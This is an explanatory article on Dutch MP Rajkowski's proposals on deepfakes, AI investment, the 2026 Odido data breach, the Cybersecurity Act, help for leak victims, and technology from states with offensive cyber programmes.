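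Since the summer of 2025 the debate has moved towards giving people rights over their own face and voice. In *Vragen van de leden Van der Werf, Six Dijkstra, Kathmann en Michon-Derkzen* (2025), four MPs asked the government about a Danish plan of this kind. Ingrid Michon-Derkzen signed for the VVD because Rajkowski was responsible for asylum at the time. The Dutch government has since published a draft bill that would add deepfakes to the law on neighbouring rights, which are related to copyright and include musicians' rights over their recordings. The explanation of the bill mentions the singer Herman van Veen, who raised the alarm about the theft of his voice. Most responses from the field to the consultation were critical, according to the law journal article *Een naburig deepfake recht*.

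Victims can invoke such a right themselves, but they first have to find out who made the fake. In early 2026, Van der Werf, Synhaeve and colleagues (2026), again including Michon-Derkzen, revived the idea of a ban in a narrower form when they asked the government to study banning "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude. This proposal is closer to what Rajkowski described in her speech than her own motion was. It targets tools with a harmful purpose and would not affect film studios or satirists, although foreign providers would be just as hard to reach.

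### Catching up in AI

By March 2026 Rajkowski was putting more weight on investment. In the same budget debate where she called for more AI in the civil service, she argued that the Netherlands had to catch up in AI. Her case included the AI facility planned for Groningen, in the north of the country, which combines a supercomputer with a centre of expertise. Such a facility can give researchers and young companies computing power they could not afford themselves. Whether it helps the wider economy depends on how many firms go on to use the technology developed there.

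Funding was the obvious obstacle. Kathmann said in the same debate that the previous state secretary had calculated that the national digitalisation strategy needed about €950 million a year, and that nobody knew how much of it central government would pay. According to the Tweede Kamer's record, she also complained that neither of the two new state secretaries for digital affairs had a budget to match the cabinet's ambitions.

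## Her proposals on cybersecurity and on technology from China and Russia

Rajkowski gave the fullest account of her cybersecurity plans in the budget debate of 2 March 2026. She made seven requests, prompted by the theft of data on about 6.2 million customers of the telecom company Odido. The government agreed to work on help for victims and was already pressing ahead with the security law she wanted sooner. It gave conditional or partial answers to most of her other requests. Her work on foreign technology is older and includes a 2022 motion on suppliers from states that use hacking and digital spying against the Netherlands.

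### The Odido breach and the dispute over fines

The hacker group ShinyHunters broke into Odido's systems on 7 and 8 February 2026. PVV MP Emiel van Dijk said the group took names, addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth, bank account numbers and details from passports and driving licences. According to his account in the record of the Tweede Kamer, Odido informed its customers, but it was journalists who revealed that the hackers also had internal notes on them. Some of the stolen information concerned victims of stalking and domestic violence. Odido refused to pay a ransom, and the group began publishing the data in stages when its ultimatum expired on 26 February.

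Van Dijk wanted the company to pay the highest fine in European privacy law, 4% of worldwide turnover. Rajkowski interrupted to ask whether he meant that politicians should decide which company pays what. He first said yes, then said that the decision was up to the regulator but that politicians should take a position. She answered that the Netherlands has a regulator and courts for such cases. She added that he could not know the whole file unless he belonged to the hacker group himself.

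She was right on the principle, because the law sets different ceilings for different breaches. Van Dijk suspected Odido of poor security and of informing customers too late, but the ceiling for breaching those specific duties is 2%. The 4% ceiling applies to breaches of basic principles, such as keeping data longer than necessary. Which ceiling applied to Odido depended on the findings of the AP, which was still investigating.

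Her other criticism, that she had not heard any solutions from Van Dijk, was less fair, because he had already suggested several. He wanted telecom companies to delete identity data within 24 hours of checking it, and Odido to pay for its customers' new documents. He also wanted the company to bear the burden of proof in damage claims. Later in the debate, when another MP proposed making the company pay for new documents, Rajkowski supported the idea.

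### Preventing data leaks

Rajkowski first asked the government to do everything it could to speed up NIS2, the EU directive on the security of organisations in important sectors. She said the Netherlands was already hopelessly behind. Member states had until October 2024 to put the directive into national law, but the Dutch government did not send its bill, the Cybersecurity Act (Cyberbeveiligingswet), to the House until June 2025. The Act obliges organisations to take security measures and report serious incidents, and the government expected it to take effect in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Tweede Kamer (2025).

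Willemijn Aerdts, the state secretary for digital economy and sovereignty, agreed that there could be no further delay and repeated the second-quarter target. She expected the justice minister to debate the bill with MPs on 16 March, but the debate took place on 23 March, according to the Tweede Kamer's record. The Tweede Kamer passed the bill on 15 April, according to the Dutch government, two weeks after Rajkowski went on leave.

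Senate committees still had questions for the government on 2 June, so the Act was unlikely to take effect on 1 July, according to Security Management's *Invoering Cyberbeveiligingswet per 1 juli lijkt onhaalbaar* (2026). The Senate approved the Act on 7 July, as reported in Digital Government's *Dutch Senate approves cyber laws set to take effect this summer* (2026). Its start date was 15 August, and its new duties apply to more than 8,000 organisations, according to Security Management's *Eerste Kamer stemt in met Cyberbeveiligingswet* (2026).

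The Netherlands was therefore about 22 months late. Rajkowski's call probably made little difference to the pace, since the coalition agreement already promised quick implementation. The Act might not have prevented the Odido theft. Aerdts pointed out that telecom companies already had a legal duty to secure their networks and that a separate inspectorate supervised them. The Act changes more for organisations in sectors without a comparable duty.

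Two of Rajkowski's other requests concerned the amount of data companies keep, since hackers cannot steal data a company has deleted. She gave the example of concert tickets, where buyers have to give their address online, even for a digital ticket, but not at the counter. She wanted the AP to advise companies clearly on when they need to keep such data.

She also wanted the AP to help companies beforehand instead of only fining them afterwards. CDA MP Zwinkels pointed out that this could be taken to mean more rules and more pressure on small firms. Rajkowski said she meant the opposite, and that a company should be able to ask for help without immediately risking a fine. Aerdts passed both requests on to the justice ministry without giving a substantive answer.

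Advice from the AP would help companies that do not know what data they may keep, but it would do much less to stop companies that knowingly ignore the rules. Kathmann said that Odido had stored too much data for far too long, and privacy law already forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. The AP would also need staff to give this advice, and Rajkowski did not say how it should pay for them.

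For the longer term, Rajkowski asked for continued support for HackShield, a foundation that makes playful lessons to teach children about the opportunities and dangers of technology. She argued that digital resilience has to start early. Kathmann, who also supported HackShield, hoped that some of its most talented pupils would become ethical hackers, who look for security flaws in order to report them. HackShield received money from schools, municipalities and private funds but none from central government. Kathmann put the cost of developing new lessons at €250,000 a year.

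Aerdts wanted to wait for an independent evaluation by Saxion University of Applied Sciences, due at the end of March. If the results were good, ministries could look for a way to support HackShield and similar projects until 2027, when digital resilience becomes compulsory in the school curriculum. Kathmann found that too uncertain and submitted a motion with Van den Berg and Dassen asking five ministries to find at least one year's funding in their existing budgets. Rajkowski did not sign the motion, although she had asked in her speech for HackShield to be kept going.

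### Prosecuting and sanctioning hackers

Rajkowski also asked whether a gap in the law let some cybercriminals go free. She had heard of suspects remotely wiping devices that the police had seized, and of courts finding that this was allowed. In her view, when police seize a laptop as evidence, the data on it matters rather than the machine. She said she would understand if the government needed time to look into this.

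Aerdts replied that the main problem was that cybercriminals often live in countries that do not cooperate with Dutch investigators. For those within reach, the justice minister was working on higher sentences for serious cybercrime. This did not answer Rajkowski's question, because a longer maximum sentence is of little use if the suspect has destroyed the evidence. Aerdts did not say whether the law on seized devices needed to change.

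Rajkowski has long favoured sanctions against hackers abroad. In April 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, she called on the EU to put Russian hackers on its sanctions list. She later submitted motions on listing cybercriminals who stay in countries without an extradition treaty, and in March 2026 she asked what the government had done with those motions.

In late June 2024, at the Netherlands' initiative, the EU put cybercriminals on its sanctions list for the first time, and it extended those sanctions a year later. This is the most concrete result on any of the requests Rajkowski made that day. Aerdts described it as joint work by two ministries, the police and prosecutors, so it is hard to tell how much Rajkowski's motions contributed.

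EU sanctions freeze a hacker's assets in the EU and bar the person from entering. They also forbid people and companies in the EU from paying the hacker, which can make a ransom payment illegal. Aerdts said that police and prosecutors considered the effect substantial, but she gave no figures. All member states have to agree to a listing, and they consider, among other things, how certain it is that a particular person was involved. Sanctions are therefore slow, and of little use against a group such as ShinyHunters until investigators know who its members are.

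### Help for victims and the cost of new documents

Finally, Rajkowski asked the government to work with regulators, data experts and companies to draw up a clear plan for victims of data leaks. She wanted it to set out which data people can replace, under what conditions, and how the government can help. She thought millions of people deserved more than advice to be careful.

She reasoned that a criminal can do little with only a name or a bank account number, but much more with a combination of name, address, account number and document details. The combination makes phishing messages more convincing, and many companies use these same details to check a caller's identity. Odido itself was still doing so in the days before the debate.

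Some of the data are very hard to change. Rajkowski called it almost impossible to replace a citizen service number, which identifies a person in government records. Some self-employed people still have an older VAT number that contains this number, because the government decided not to replace the old ones when it introduced a safer format. Bank account numbers are not easy to change either. Rajkowski had spent the previous days asking banks and payment experts about this, and learned that the whole banking system is built around these numbers. She said she would propose a round table with experts, and perhaps Odido, because the people she had spoken to did not really know the answer either.

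ChristenUnie MP Don Ceder asked who should pay to replace documents after a data leak. Victims can claim compensation for actual damage, but they have to show that someone misused their data. Ceder wanted people to be able to replace their documents before that happened. He suggested that a company should in principle cover the cost if it had leaked a combination of data that makes fraud easier. Rajkowski called the idea very interesting and offered to join a proposal. She thought the organisation that leaked the data should pay, certainly for a passport or driving licence. She also found it unfair that some municipalities charge a fine on top of the normal replacement fee, which Utrecht had stopped doing.

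Aerdts promised to work on a plan for victims with her colleague at the justice ministry. On the costs, she said that people who believed they were entitled to compensation could go to the civil courts. When Ceder raised the point again, Kathmann, who was chairing the debate, said she expected the plan to cover it. Aerdts added nothing, so Ceder got no commitment that companies would pay. At the end of the debate, Rajkowski submitted a motion on help for victims.

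The government and Rajkowski also disagreed about whether a new passport helps. Rajkowski said she would apply for one. Aerdts advised against it, because a new passport has a new document number but the same citizen service number, and a criminal cannot open a bank account with a document number alone. Van Dijk called this naive. He said almost five million unique documents had leaked. At the €50 to €100 he mentioned for a new one, replacing them all would cost €250 million to €500 million.

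A new identity document protects people when a company asks for the document number to check who is calling. But the company could also stop accepting leaked data as proof of identity, which would be far cheaper than replacing millions of passports. Rajkowski also preferred to change how people prove their identity. She wanted digital wallets that let people identify themselves without leaving all their data with every company, as long as people with few digital skills could use them too. She admitted that this was still some way off, and Aerdts confirmed that the Dutch public wallet would not be fully ready in 2026.

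### Suppliers from states with an offensive cyber programme

A hostile state may be able to get into a network through a supplier that already has access. Makers of routers, cameras and software often send updates to their products, and a government with power over the maker could use those updates to spy or cause a breakdown. The Dutch government therefore considers whether a supplier comes from a state with an offensive cyber programme, meaning organised hacking or digital spying against other countries.

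The idea is older than Rajkowski's time in parliament. In 2018 the Dutch government decided to stop using antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky as a precaution. It said that Russia had an offensive cyber programme aimed at the Netherlands, that Russian law could force the company to cooperate, and that antivirus software has deep access to a computer. It knew of no cases of misuse in the Netherlands. Since the end of 2019 the government has also been able to order telecom operators to keep particular suppliers out of the critical parts of their networks, a power that arose from the debate about Chinese equipment for 5G.

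In March 2022 State Secretary Van Huffelen promised to investigate how central government could keep equipment and software from such states out of its tenders. A week later, on 29 March, Rajkowski submitted a motion with PVV MP Van Weerdenburg to extend the investigation to vital infrastructure. In the motion, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Digitale overheid, datagebruik en algoritmen, digitale identiteit*, they warned that states use digital means to spy on the Netherlands, influence it or, in the worst case, sabotage vital infrastructure.

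They asked the cabinet to scan the vital sector, especially its core systems, for equipment or software from organisations in countries with "an offensive cyber agenda aimed at the Netherlands". The cabinet was to use the results in its investigation of tenders. Van Huffelen left the decision to the House and set no conditions.

The request was modest because it involved only finding the products, not removing them. It was also a sensible first step, because the government cannot judge what replacing them would cost or achieve until it knows where they are. The wording covers Chinese cameras and telecom equipment, but the motion names no product, company or country. A thorough scan would be hard, because the operators of vital infrastructure know their systems better than the government does, and a device with a European brand may contain Chinese parts.

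In March 2023 the government applied the same test to phones. It advised central government staff not to have apps on their work devices from countries with an offensive cyber programme aimed at the Netherlands. The best-known example was TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The government also planned to set up work phones so that staff could install only apps it had approved. The advice on phones did not implement the 2022 motion, which was about vital infrastructure.

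One objection to such policies is that the government may act without evidence that a supplier has done anything wrong, as with Kaspersky, which is hard on a company that has behaved properly. But waiting for proof is risky, because a hidden weakness may be discovered only when an attacker uses it. The strength of the case for restricting a product depends on what the product can reach. A camera on a closed network gives an attacker far fewer opportunities than software that controls a power grid.

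Deleting an app from a work phone costs almost nothing, whereas replacing telecom equipment before it wears out is expensive and can interrupt service. The motion's emphasis on core systems therefore makes sense, although Rajkowski and Van Weerdenburg did not specify in it who would pay if the scan revealed a serious problem.

The test is also based on what a state does, so it applies equally to Russia and any other country that targets the Netherlands. This partly addresses the complaint that such measures single out China. Without the words "aimed at the Netherlands", the test could also cover Western countries, which have offensive capabilities of their own. In the 2026 debate, Van den Berg suggested using the Dutch military's cyber command against criminals abroad. However, the government decides which states meet the description, partly using intelligence that outsiders cannot check.

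The test largely does not cover American technology, although many MPs were more worried about it by 2026. Kathmann said in the March debate that the Netherlands ran almost entirely on American computers, from the tax authority to the railways. The tax authority was buying its new VAT system from an American company, and SP MP Beckerman asked whether this meant President Trump could stop Dutch VAT revenue from coming in. An ally can cut off a service or demand data without hacking anyone, and a scan for suppliers from hostile states would not reveal that risk.

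Rajkowski emphasised this dependence less in her own speech but raised it in questions to Aerdts. She asked how firmly the EU would dare to stand up to the United States over a minimum age for social media, and suggested working with like-minded countries if the European route failed. Aerdts said she would take the advice into account.

Rajkowski also pressed Aerdts on sea cables, which carry most international data traffic. Aerdts agreed that the Netherlands badly needed new ones and that companies were struggling to finance them, but she had no budget for them. Rajkowski then asked whether the country was about to miss a deadline for a transatlantic connection, and whether it had six months or two years left. Kathmann added that, according to the industry, big technology companies would control the whole market within two years if the government did not invest. Aerdts promised to come back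 to both points later in the debate.
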